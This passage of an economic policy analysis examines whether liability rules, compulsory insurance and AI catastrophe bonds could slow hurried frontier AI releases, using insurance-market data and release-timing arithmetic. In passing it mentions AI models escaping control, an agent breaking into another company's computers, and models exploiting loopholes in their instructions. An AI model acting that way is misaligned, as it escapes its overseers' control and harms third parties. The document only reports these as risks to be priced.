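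Insurers could pay for better inspections, but *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes pressure from brokers and clients to keep the process light. An insurer that asks for too much can lose the customer to a competitor.

The weakness of cyber insurance pricing became obvious in 2019 and 2020, when ransomware claims rose sharply. Insurers had not expected this and doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Such increases come too late to prevent the losses that caused them, and careful customers may have to pay them too.

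Insurers also worried that one attack could hit many customers at once, since companies use the same operating systems and cloud providers. Many insurers responded by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. Businesses also depend on a few frontier models, so a flaw in one could produce claims from many customers together. An AI policy with similar exclusions would not cover some of the harms for which the ARCH Act would make developers liable.

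Some of the data is missing because of liability itself. Insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee the investigation of an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff report that these lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because a plaintiff could use it in court. The insurer may save money on that claim but loses information it could have used to price the next policy. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked.

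Other writers think cyber insurance has done better. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* says that insurers do reduce premiums for good safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout notes that some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, partly with cloud providers' help. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes require particular safeguards, but doubt that insurers know which ones matter most or can check that they work.

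The two sides may both be right, if insurers enforce a few basic precautions and price everything else crudely. An AI insurer could likewise require a fixed set of tests before any release, but it couldn't simply reuse the precautions cyber insurers require. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, so she has a commercial reason to emphasise that gap.

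Trout also defends crude pricing. A premium based on a company's size still rises as the company deploys its models more widely, so it discourages excessive activity even if it doesn't encourage the company to take more care. But the effect on release timing would be small. If a developer paid 1 per cent of its revenue in premiums, a month's delay in the base case would cost it about $198 million instead of $200 million. That would lengthen its delay by less than a day.

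### Foreseen and unforeseen disasters

Trout's broader reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is that insurers have priced some rare disasters well with very little data. He compares insurers' record in four areas and concludes that they do fairly well when they know they are covering a risk, even a very uncertain one, and badly when they have not thought of the risk. His main measure is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers typically aim for 40 to 60 per cent, and a ratio above 90 per cent suggests they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims.

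Nuclear power is his best case. Insurers estimated one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor, which was much closer to the truth than the government's estimate. They have since passed less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence in their prices. But policy limits protected them from the worst losses, so they successfully priced only a small part of the harm.

Insuring **terrorism** went much worse. Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included it in commercial policies for no extra charge. The attacks caused roughly $80 billion in damage, of which $32.5 billion fell on insurers. Insurers quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices, and the cost of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Some large construction projects stopped because banks would not lend without insurance, and the government had to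 support the market.

Life insurers had modelled **pandemics** for years and came through Covid fairly well. Property insurers took heavy losses on policies that cover lost business income, because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them.

Insurers' record on **cyberattacks** is disputed. In 2017 the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $60 million and $3 billion of insured losses respectively, yet the loss ratio for cyber insurance was only 32.4 per cent. That ratio makes the industry's record look better than it was, because it covers only cyber policies. Trout notes that in the 2010s cyber risks also surprised insurers who had sold ordinary property and casualty policies without noticing that these exposed them to cyber losses.

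Trout blames the later surge in cyber losses on the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. As support, he points out that premiums and loss ratios later returned to their earlier levels. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in ransomware claims to 2019, before the pandemic. Insurers had also raised premiums steeply, which would have lowered the loss ratio whatever caused the claims. The pandemic probably made the surge worse but was not its only cause.

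The terrorism case also shows that insurers can know about a danger and still fail to price it. American insurers had seen attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and still charged nothing extra for terrorism. They had not imagined a much larger one. For frontier AI, researchers have already described many of the worst possibilities, including engineered diseases and models that escape control, so an insurer could knowingly decide to cover them. But rushed testing makes it more likely that a developer will miss an ability nobody thought to look for, and Trout's own evidence suggests that insurers would price that risk worst.

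Making insurers work through imagined disasters is one way to reduce such surprises. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year, the Treasury describes an attack in detail, and most insurers in the market must estimate what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario involving nuclear plants produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The federal terrorism insurance programme that runs the exercise costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

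An AI version of the Treasury's exercise would help insurers estimate H, the cost of a disaster in the release-date formula. Pricing a release also requires p, the chance of a disaster, and k, how quickly testing reduces that chance. The exercise would not supply p or k, because it asks insurers to assume that the attack has happened. Another problem, which Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, is that an AI catastrophe could spread worldwide and set off further disasters, unlike the fairly specific attacks in the terrorism scenarios.

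### Is frontier AI more like nuclear power or cyber?

The answer depends on whether one looks at the customers or at the danger.

| | Nuclear power | Cyber | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers to inspect | Owners of 95 American reactors | Companies in every industry | A handful of developers |
| Pace of change | Reactors run for decades | Attackers change tactics from year to year | Developers release new top models within months |
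| Main causes of harm | Accidents | Deliberate attacks | Both |
| Testing before harm occurs | Nobody can stage a meltdown to see what happens | Insurers can scan for weaknesses | Testers can attack a model cheaply |
| Losses from one flaw | Mostly at one site | Many customers at once | Many customers at once |

With so few frontier developers, an insurer could study each one closely, as nuclear insurers do. But reactors kept operating in much the same way for years, so nuclear insurers could improve their judgment without starting again every few months. AI changes even faster than cyber risks do, and one flaw can spread just as widely. The accuracy of the nuclear estimate is therefore weak evidence that insurers could price a new model.

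The strongest reason for optimism about pricing is that red-teaming, in which testers attack a live AI system, costs little. Trout argues that this makes data easier to collect for AI than it was for early nuclear power. An insurer with its own testers would not have to rely on the developer's answers to a questionnaire. Testing could also slow a rushed release, even if the insurer priced the results badly. If the law required insurance and the insurer needed two weeks with the finished model before offering cover, the developer could not release the model within days of finishing it.

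Red-teaming works best for failures that happen often. An insurer can measure in an afternoon that attackers get past a filter in 3 out of 100 attempts. It cannot use the same tests to measure a 1 per cent chance that the model causes a $100 billion accident, because that chance depends on what criminals, customers and the model itself do after release. Some insurers have long guaranteed the performance of narrow AI systems. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can price AI risks that produce frequent, visible losses, such as crashes of self-driving cars, but they have doubts about general-purpose models and AI agents.

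Legislators could give insurers more information for setting prices. Both sides of the debate welcome California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff consider such reporting more useful than new liability. They also note that the act limits penalties to $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage.

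Trout would combine reporting with strict liability for certain catastrophes. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by hiding evidence that its customer was careless. Strict liability holds the customer liable whether or not it was careless, so the insurer gains more from preventing accidents. His example is workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made American employers liable for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions also changed over those years, so insurers were responsible for only some of the improvement. Under strict liability, developers and their insurers would still have a reason to hide evidence that a model had caused the harm.

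### The market in late 2026

Many insurers have so far responded to AI by declining to cover it. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American policies, has written three optional exclusions for generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as libel, from a company's general liability policy. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a company's products or completed work.

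Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests and that the exclusions began taking effect as early as January 2026. WR Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG also sought permission for exclusions but told a regulator it had "no plans to implement" them immediately.

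Nobody yet knows how much cover businesses have lost. Rosanes (2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*) counted 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August. No insurer offered a replacement under state-approved terms. By September, the standard exclusion was on thousands of policies (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). By November, exclusions were also spreading through policies that cover professional mistakes (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). But most insurers' policies still did not mention AI, and Rosanes (2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*) expects this to cause disputes over claims.

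These exclusions do little to discourage racing directly, because they mostly affect businesses that use AI and apply however carefully the developer tested its model. They could discourage it indirectly if businesses without cover demand that developers promise to pay for any harm. Anthropic has already made some promises of this kind with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An uncapped promise leaves more of the cost with the company that chooses the release date, but it helps only the customers who have one.

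Several start-ups sell dedicated AI cover, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Much of the demand comes from young AI companies that need to reassure business customers. This gives insurers a reason to test products, but mainly for failures that would upset those customers, which developers already have a commercial reason to avoid. Trout writes that insurers do not want to sell policies that explicitly cover AI catastrophes.

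Frontier developers hold ordinary business policies. Trout lists three that matter: general liability for injuries and property damage, cover for professional mistakes in technology, and cyber insurance. Few mention AI, though American courts tend to resolve unclear wording in the customer's favour. These policies almost certainly exclude nuclear harm, warlike acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any one mistake. If a flaw led to 50 lawsuits under a policy with a $5 million limit per mistake, the insurer would pay at most $5 million for all of them.

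Even lawsuits over much smaller harms have strained this cover. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough insurance for the multibillion-dollar claims against them. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not cover its full $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the cost of insuring its directors and executives has been rising. Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company told investors its policies “may not provide sufficient coverage” for AI incidents. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also warned that insurers may lack both the money and the expertise to cover a catastrophe.

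The prices that insurers mentioned to Trout also suggest how uncertain they are about the risk, and probably include a charge for that uncertainty. Insurers would want 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for typical cyber policies and 0.3 to 3 per cent for cover against professional mistakes in technology. At their usual loss ratio, the AI premium would mean that they expected to pay the full limit about once every 17 to 42 years.

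Even perfect pricing would have little effect at this scale. Trout expects about $500 million to be the most cover anyone will sell, which would cost $50 million a year at a 10 per cent premium. In the base case, a month's delay costs $200 million, so a developer that could avoid the entire premium by testing would delay release by only about a week to do so. A refusal to insure could still cause a longer delay, but only if the law required cover for release.

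*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes four policies to build a strong American market for AI insurance. Allen wants insurance to speed up the adoption of AI instead of slowing it. Insurance could do that and still slow hurried releases if insurers learn to tell them from careful ones, but cheap cover for everyone would speed up hurried and careful releases alike.

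*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists eight things insurers need to offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030: incident data, catastrophe models, safety standards, well-designed contracts, and better ways to select customers, set prices, monitor risks and handle claims. It finds the current trend unfavourable because AI agents seem to be gaining abilities faster than they gain reliability. It treats the worst cases, such as biological weapons and loss of control, as a separate problem, for which it suggests an insurer owned by the developers, special liability rules, government support and catastrophe bonds.

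## Catastrophe bonds for AI

A catastrophe bond moves the risk of a disaster to investors, who earn a high yield and lose their money if the disaster happens. The investors pay up front, so the cover doesn't depend on how much capital insurers have. In late November 2026 the market stood at $67.6 billion, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. (Artemis is a trade news site, and ILS stands for insurance-linked securities.)

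### How an ordinary catastrophe bond works

Suppose a Florida insurer wants $200 million of protection against a very destructive hurricane.

1. The insurer, known as the sponsor, sets up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to run the bond.
2. The vehicle sells $200 million of bonds to hedge funds and other large investors, usually for about three years.
3. It keeps their money as collateral in safe assets, so the money is there even if the insurer gets into trouble.
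4. The insurer pays the vehicle a premium each year. Investors receive this premium plus the interest on the collateral, and the two together make up the coupon.
5. If a hurricane meets the trigger, a condition written into the contract, the vehicle pays some or all of the collateral to the insurer. Investors lose that amount.
6. If no hurricane does, investors get their money back when the bond ends.

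The price of the protection is the spread, the part of the coupon above the interest on the collateral. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) gives an average spread of 6.63 per cent, on bonds whose investors could expect to lose about 2.9 per cent of their money each year. At those rates the Florida insurer would pay $13.3 million a year for protection that pays out $5.8 million a year on average. The multiple is the spread divided by the expected loss, which is 2.29 here. Investors want more than their expected loss because they could lose everything at once and the estimate may be wrong.

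### A coupon that follows a safety index

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that frontier developers sponsor their own catastrophe bonds. Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, which BlueDot Stories' *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?* describes as a startup that helps insurers price AI risks. A market in AI bonds would need that service, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

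Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of its safety practices. The index could draw on work by new auditing bodies and by METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. Developers would have to publish risk measures and let in outside auditors before investors would buy the bonds. Regulators could also require a minimum amount of bond cover as a condition of a licence.

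Reti and Weil estimate that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money a year. They calculate the developer's yearly payment, as a share of the collateral, as

expected loss + multiple × expected loss

With a multiple of 4, the payment is 2 + 8 = 10 per cent, and with a multiple of 6, it is 2 + 12 = 14 per cent. Artemis includes the expected loss in the multiple, so on its measure these bonds would have multiples of 5 to 7. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $500 million of collateral at 10 per cent, or about $350 million at 14 per cent.

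The first AI bonds might cost more than that. The cyber insurer Beazley paid an average of 10.71 times the expected loss on its 2024 bonds, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded*. At that multiple, an AI bond would cost 21.4 per cent a year, and $50 million would support only $234 million of collateral. Beazley paid 6.84 times the expected loss on its next bonds, in late 2025, which is within Reti and Weil's range.

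Investors don't always charge so much for a man-made danger. Artemis reports that the insurer AXA XL sponsored a terrorism bond in 2026 with an expected loss of 2.16 per cent and a spread of 6 per cent, a multiple of only 2.8. But that bond relied on an existing computer model of terrorism losses, and the modelling of AI losses is at an earlier stage. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, from the cyber-loss modelling firm CyberCube, sorts possible AI losses into six families of event to help insurers anticipate where the losses will fall.

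### Could the coupon move a release date?

Bonds worth $500 million would cover 0.5 per cent of the $100 billion accident in the earlier examples. For a developer with $20 billion in assets, they would raise the collectable share of the harm from 0.2 to 0.205. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is still at most 5 per cent of the harm. Even if investors moved all $67.6 billion in catastrophe bonds from hurricanes and earthquakes to AI, it would not cover the accident.

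The payments are small too. Anthropic earned $10 million about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. In the release example, a month's delay costs the developer $200 million. If another month of testing improved the developer's index rating enough to cut its payment from 14 to 10 per cent on $100 million of collateral, it would save $4 million a year, enough to cover about 14 hours of delay. If testing eliminated the whole $10 million payment, the saving would cover a day and a half.

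Much larger bonds could make a difference, partly because they are expensive. If investors charge five times the expected loss, and the charge falls in step with the risk, each dollar of expected loss that testing removes saves the developer five dollars. For the developer with $20 billion in assets and a rival that releases at once, testing initially cuts expected liability by $100 million a month, half the reduction needed to justify waiting. A one-year bond of $4 billion against the same 1 per cent risk would supply the other half, because its price would start at $200 million and initially fall by $100 million for each month of testing. An insurer that charged a fair premium would have to provide $20 billion of cover to have the same effect.

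That calculation favors the bond because part of the price, as with an expensive insurance policy, reflects uncertainty that more testing might not reduce. If the price fell only by the expected loss, the developer would need $20 billion of bonds, and five such developers would need more than the entire catastrophe bond market. The index would also have to respond within days, as an insurer's prices would, or managers in a hurry could release the model and deal with the rating later.

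### Moral hazard and the index

Like any insurance, the bond can make a developer less careful. Suppose a developer faces a 5 per cent chance of a $100 million accident and has sold a bond that would cover all of it. Without the bond, tests that halved the chance would save the developer $2.5 million. With the bond and a fixed coupon, the tests would save it nothing until it sold its next bond. To restore the incentive, better tests would have to cut the developer's yearly payment by at least $2.5 million, or 2.5 per cent of the collateral. Reti and Weil don't say how large the surcharge would be. The lost incentive matters less for a ruinous accident, because the developer would lose its own $20 billion with or without a small bond.

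The index also has to measure the right things. If the method is public, a developer can prepare its models for the listed tests, or run many quick tests and skip a slow one that might have found something. Raters paid by the developer would have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors Weil criticises. A neutral body could assign raters in rotation and forbid them from selling advice to the companies they rate. These rules would make the raters more independent, but wouldn't help if nobody knew how to test for the danger.

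Trading among investors offers a partial check on ratings. Investors who thought a rating too generous could sell the developer's bonds, and the falling price would be a public warning. But the fall costs the developer nothing until it sells new bonds, perhaps two years after the hurried release.

### Choosing the trigger

Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger and expect early bonds to experiment with several.

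| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Incentive for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court award against the developer | Slow, often years | High, since a court has examined the harm and its cause | Strong, but only for harm that victims can prove |
| Parametric: a measured event, such as an AI gaining resources above a set amount | Fast | Uncertain, since the event may happen without harm, or harm without the event | Strong, but the developer may prevent the measured event without reducing the danger |
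| Industry index: AI losses across all companies pass a set total | In between, since somebody has to add up the losses | Avoids deciding which company was to blame, but not which losses AI caused | Weak, since rivals' accidents count too |

A court award is a poor payout trigger for a three-year bond. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident, and investors would not want their money locked up for that long. Most ordinary catastrophe bonds do pay according to the sponsor's own losses, but an insurer can add up its hurricane claims without waiting for a court to decide who is liable. Artemis puts these bonds at 81 per cent of those issued in the second quarter of 2026, against 15 per cent for bonds tied to industry indexes and 3 per cent for those with parametric triggers.

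With parametric triggers, a developer can cause the event that makes its own bond pay, a problem that weather bonds don't have. Suppose OpenAI had sold a bond that paid out if one of its agents broke into another company's computers. The intrusion at Hugging Face would have triggered it, although the harm was small. If the money went to OpenAI, the company could profit from its agent's escape. Reti and Weil's proposal would prevent this. A technical failure would move the collateral into escrow, where neither side can touch it, and the money would go out only after a court confirmed liability. Victims would know the money existed but would still have to wait for the court.

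An industry index weakens each company's incentive to reduce its own risk. If five developers each have a 0.4 per cent chance of causing the covered losses, the total chance is about 2 per cent. A developer that halves its own risk lowers the total to about 1.8 per cent, so a price based on the total falls by a tenth instead of by half. Reti and Weil would use the safety surcharge to correct for this, which makes the bond depend even more on the quality of the safety index.

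All three triggers need a definition of harm caused by AI. A reader of the AI Frontiers newsletter, which published the proposal, asked what would happen if an AI controlled a fund held in a person's name, or helped someone get a biological weapon that the person then used. Models from several companies might also act together. Hurricane bonds can use wind speeds and insurance claims, which people have recorded for decades. A bond for AI would need new definitions, and lawyers would contest them after a disaster.

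Another reader objected that the catastrophes people fear most would leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry". Reti and Weil argue, much as Trout does, that better safety standards would also make extinction less likely. But the coupon would not reflect the risk of extinction, because investors would not be alive to bear the loss on their bonds and so have no reason to charge for it. Trout's government fee could include that risk.

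### Finding buyers, and reading the price

Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because an earthquake in Japan seldom coincides with a stock market crash. An AI catastrophe, however, would probably send technology shares down just as bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. Because that bet would lose money whenever shares rose, investors would want a higher coupon to compensate. A pension fund that already owns a lot of Nvidia stock might not buy the bonds at all.

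Reti and Weil think a failure to sell the bonds would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might also mean that investors found the trigger vague, already held too many technology shares, or didn't trust the index. A developer whose bonds failed to sell could give any of these explanations, and outsiders would have trouble proving it wrong.

Prices are ambiguous in the same way. The cost of Beazley's cyber bonds, relative to expected loss, fell by 36 per cent between 2024 and late 2025. The rating agency AM Best thinks the sponsors' openness with investors may explain the fall better than the end of a charge for novelty, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. A discount for openness would be useful in AI, where developers hold most of the evidence. But prices also move for reasons unrelated to the sponsor. Across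 all catastrophe bonds, the average multiple fell from 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023 to 2.29 three years later, as investors competed to buy. A developer's coupon could halve in the same way even if the company ran no extra tests. Comparing developers that sell similar bonds in the same month would remove most of this noise.

### AI risk bonds for present-day systems

A separate 2026 proposal for "AI risk bonds" uses the same structure but targets failures of today's systems, such as a model exploiting a loophole in its instructions or repeatedly giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. Each developer would write its own trigger before the sale. Accredited auditors would rate both the trigger and the company's risk management, and investors would set the yield.

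The proposal includes a simple economic model. An investor chooses between a safe asset that returns r per dollar and a bond that returns R, or nothing if the trigger is met. If p is the chance of that and a measures the investor's dislike of risk, the bond's return settles where both choices are equally attractive:

(1 − p) · (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

If a is 1, the safe asset returns $1.04 and p is 2 per cent, the bond has to return about $1.078. The proposal's main result is that a developer can lower this return by making its system more predictable to investors. If the developer discloses more about its system, and investors become 20 per cent less uncertain about its effects while expecting the same effect on average, then under the model's assumptions p falls to about 0.8 per cent and the bond has to return only $1.054. Developers would therefore have a reason to be open as well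 as safe. Disclosure could also reveal that a system is worse than investors thought, in which case the yield would rise and the developer would have been better off not disclosing.

The model leaves out rivals and release dates, so it shows that a safer developer pays less but not whether the saving is worth a delay. It also shows a weakness in letting developers write their own triggers. According to the proposal, investors would demand a higher yield if a trigger were too narrow. In the model, though, a trigger that is harder to meet lowers p, so investors accept a lower yield. A developer could therefore get a cheap bond by covering only accidents that hardly ever happen. Someone other than the investors, such as a regulator or large customers, would have to insist on wider cover.

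Bonds may also be unnecessary for many present-day harms. After Google's Gemini falsely named a Brazilian man as the owner of a betting site, a court ordered the company to pay him about $4,000, which it can afford without bond investors. A bond's collateral would be more useful to the victims of a startup that might go bankrupt before it paid them.

### Bonds on the market in 2026

No developer appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond. Artemis's list of risks covered by bonds issued in the first half of 2026 includes storms, earthquakes, wildfires, terrorism, healthcare costs and cyber risk, but not AI liability. In September, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Evans, 2026) still treated AI as something for the future. By then, the year's only cyber bond had come from the reinsurer Hannover Re, and it covers cloud outages with a parametric trigger.

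Bonds for data centres are a different product. *AI to drive catastrophe bond expansion, including into data centre risks* (Willard, 2026) reports an investment manager's view that AI will push the market towards them. Such a bond would pay a building's owner after a storm or fire. Its price would depend on the weather and the building's construction, not on how long the developer had tested the models running inside. By making data centres cheaper to insure, these bonds might even help developers build them faster.

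Some investors in cyber catastrophe bonds may already be carrying AI risk that they have not priced. Insurers treat AI as something that makes cyberattacks worse, not as a separate danger, according to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from general release in 2026 because of what attackers might do with it, and Artemis notes that such advances could expose existing cyber bonds to attacks that their risk models left out. The investment manager Man Group expects the bonds to withstand this because they pay only when a single event causes very large losses, as Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news* reports. If investors decided that new AI models had made cyber bonds riskier, they would charge more to the insurers that sponsor the bonds. The insurers might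 then pass the cost on to the hospitals and businesses they cover, while the developer that released the model would pay none of it.

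## Racing motives that a liability charge does not reach

Strict liability, compulsory insurance and catastrophe bonds all work by making an accident more expensive for the developer. They delay a release only if waiting costs the developer less than the extra testing saves in expected damages. In the base case of the release-date formula, testing initially reduces a fully liable developer's expected damages by $500 million a month, so a developer that would lose more than that each month by waiting releases immediately. Developers have at least five reasons to hurry, and some people would value releasing sooner at far more than $500 million a month for just one of them.

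| Reason to hurry | Where it enters the formula | Can a charge outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and market share | The cost of waiting (v) | Often |
| A startup's need to keep its funding | v, which includes the chance that the company fails | Partly, through compulsory insurance |
| Belief in a decisive prize | v, which becomes enormous | Hardly ever |
| Fear of a less careful rival | v, which includes harm the rival might do | Mainly if the rival faces the charge too |
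| National rivalry | v, and also the collectable share (s) if lawmakers limit liability | No |

### Revenue and market share

The commercial motive is well documented. Trout points out that investors in 2025 valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which makes sense only if they expected a very large market. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's best. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative.

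A liability charge works well against the commercial motive because both can be measured in money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion a month, so the $500 million threshold is about 9 per cent of a month's revenue. Under full liability, the company would delay a release if a month's wait cost it less than $500 million. This seems likely for a modest update to an existing model, but less likely for a model that could win business customers for years.

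Damages would also correct a bias in which problems developers fix. Trout argues that competition already makes them work on hallucinations, the false claims that models present as fact, because banks and other cautious customers won't buy an unreliable model. Preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. As evidence, he cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer of them answered "much more" when the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and Trout infers that research on catastrophes is the most neglected. Responses to a small change in wording are weak evidence of how companies spend their money, but his argument about customers is convincing without the survey.

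### A startup's need to keep its funding

Trout thinks startup managers often fear losing their investors more than they fear a disaster, because a company that stalls may have to close or sell itself to an owner who wants faster growth. He infers this from the startups' heavy losses and doesn't cite a case in which a developer shortened its tests to please investors.

Suppose a startup is worth $5 billion, and each month of delay adds 4 percentage points to the chance that it fails. Then v is $200 million a month, even if the company sells almost nothing. A catastrophic accident would destroy the same $5 billion, so the owners only need to compare the two chances of losing it. Testing initially lowers the chance of an accident by half a percentage point a month, so the owners will wait only if delay adds less than that to the monthly chance of failure.

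Compulsory insurance changes that comparison, but stricter liability doesn't, because the owners have nothing more to lose. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover would start at $200 million and initially fall by $100 million for each month of testing. With insurance required, the owners would wait if a month's delay added less than 2.5 percentage points to the chance of failure, but at 4 points they would still release immediately.

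The premium also drains a company that is short of cash, which could make its managers more anxious to start selling. But if every startup has to buy insurance, investors have less reason to abandon one for waiting.

### Belief in a decisive prize

Some developers may think the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system will gain a lasting advantage. Friedman says the possible gains include a disproportionate share of the market, easier access to capital, and perhaps dominant geopolitical leverage.

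If a company values the prize at $10 trillion and thinks a month's delay lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point, waiting costs it $100 billion a month, 200 times the threshold in the base case. Even if the delay lowered its chance by only 0.01 percentage points, waiting would cost $1 billion, enough to make a fully liable developer release at once. The expected harm from an immediate release would have to be $200 billion to balance a cost of $100 billion a month. That would take, for example, a 1 per cent chance of a $20 trillion disaster, which no developer could pay for.

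Trout cites industry leaders' public statements as evidence of this motive. Dario Amodei has compared a future AI system to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Demis Hassabis has predicted changes ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution. Trout concludes that such leaders believe winning the race would come close to deciding the fate of humanity. He adds that this belief affects their behaviour whether or not it is true.

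However, these statements show only that the leaders expect AI to matter enormously, not that they expect the first company to keep the gains. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared "Welcome to the AGI era" when GPT-6 Astra came out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.) Two months later, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so they evidently did not think OpenAI had won. A leader who believes the first company will keep the gains could reply that the system that matters hasn't arrived yet.

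If developers do hold this belief, an insurance mandate is the only one of the three levers likely to stop them, because an insurer could refuse to cover them. A windfall clause, under which a developer promises in advance to give away extraordinary profits, would address the motive more directly by making the prize smaller, but it would do little to restrain someone who wanted power more than profit.

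### Fear of a less careful rival

In remarks that Friedman quotes, Elon Musk explained why he joined the race. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI and humanoid robots because he didn't want to "make Terminator real". He then decided that the technology was coming whether he built it or not, and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant". He now describes his approach as "pedal to the metal".

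Musk argues that staying out of the race would achieve nothing. He has a great deal to gain by joining, so this public explanation may not be his whole reason. A liability charge would still give a developer who believes this argument a reason to hesitate, because he would have to count the damages he might owe even if he thought that joining added nothing to the world's risk. A developer can't avoid paying for an accident its own model caused by showing that another company would probably have caused a similar one later.

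A more difficult case is a developer that thinks it prevents harm by staying ahead of a careless rival. Under its updated Preparedness Framework, the rules it sets itself for testing and releasing dangerous models, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This written policy is better evidence than an interview because it sets out in advance how a rival's behaviour could weaken a developer's precautions.

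In the formula, this fear adds the harm expected from the rival to v. Suppose a careful developer believes that each month of delay gives a careless rival a 10 per cent chance of taking its place, and that this would cause an extra $1.5 billion of expected harm. If the developer cares about that harm as much as its own money, waiting costs it $350 million a month instead of $200 million, and its delay falls from 1.8 months to about three weeks.

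A liability charge on only the careful developer would make it wait longer but would not affect the rival it fears. Charging both can reduce the fear, because the rival then has its own reason to test. This works best if the rival must carry insurance, since a company with few assets could ignore a large liability. Some of the fear would probably remain, because a developer that distrusts its rival's judgment may also doubt that the rival will respond sensibly to a premium.

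### National rivalry

Governments want their own countries to have the strongest AI, and developers sometimes give the same reason for moving quickly. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A company that wants government support has an obvious reason to write this, so their statement doesn't prove that national rivalry affects any particular release date.

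National rivalry probably affects the law more than it affects managers' decisions. Lawmakers who fear falling behind China may limit the liability of American developers. If Congress capped damages at $20 billion, the collectable share for the $100 billion accident would be 0.2, and a developer facing a rival that releases at once would not wait at all. The government can also raise v by offering large contracts to whichever company is ready first.

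All three levers depend on governments to create or enforce them, so they are poorly suited to restraining a race between governments. An international agreement would address that race more directly. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman supports one in some form, arguing that the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules even while they compete.

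### Would $80 billion in cash change anything?

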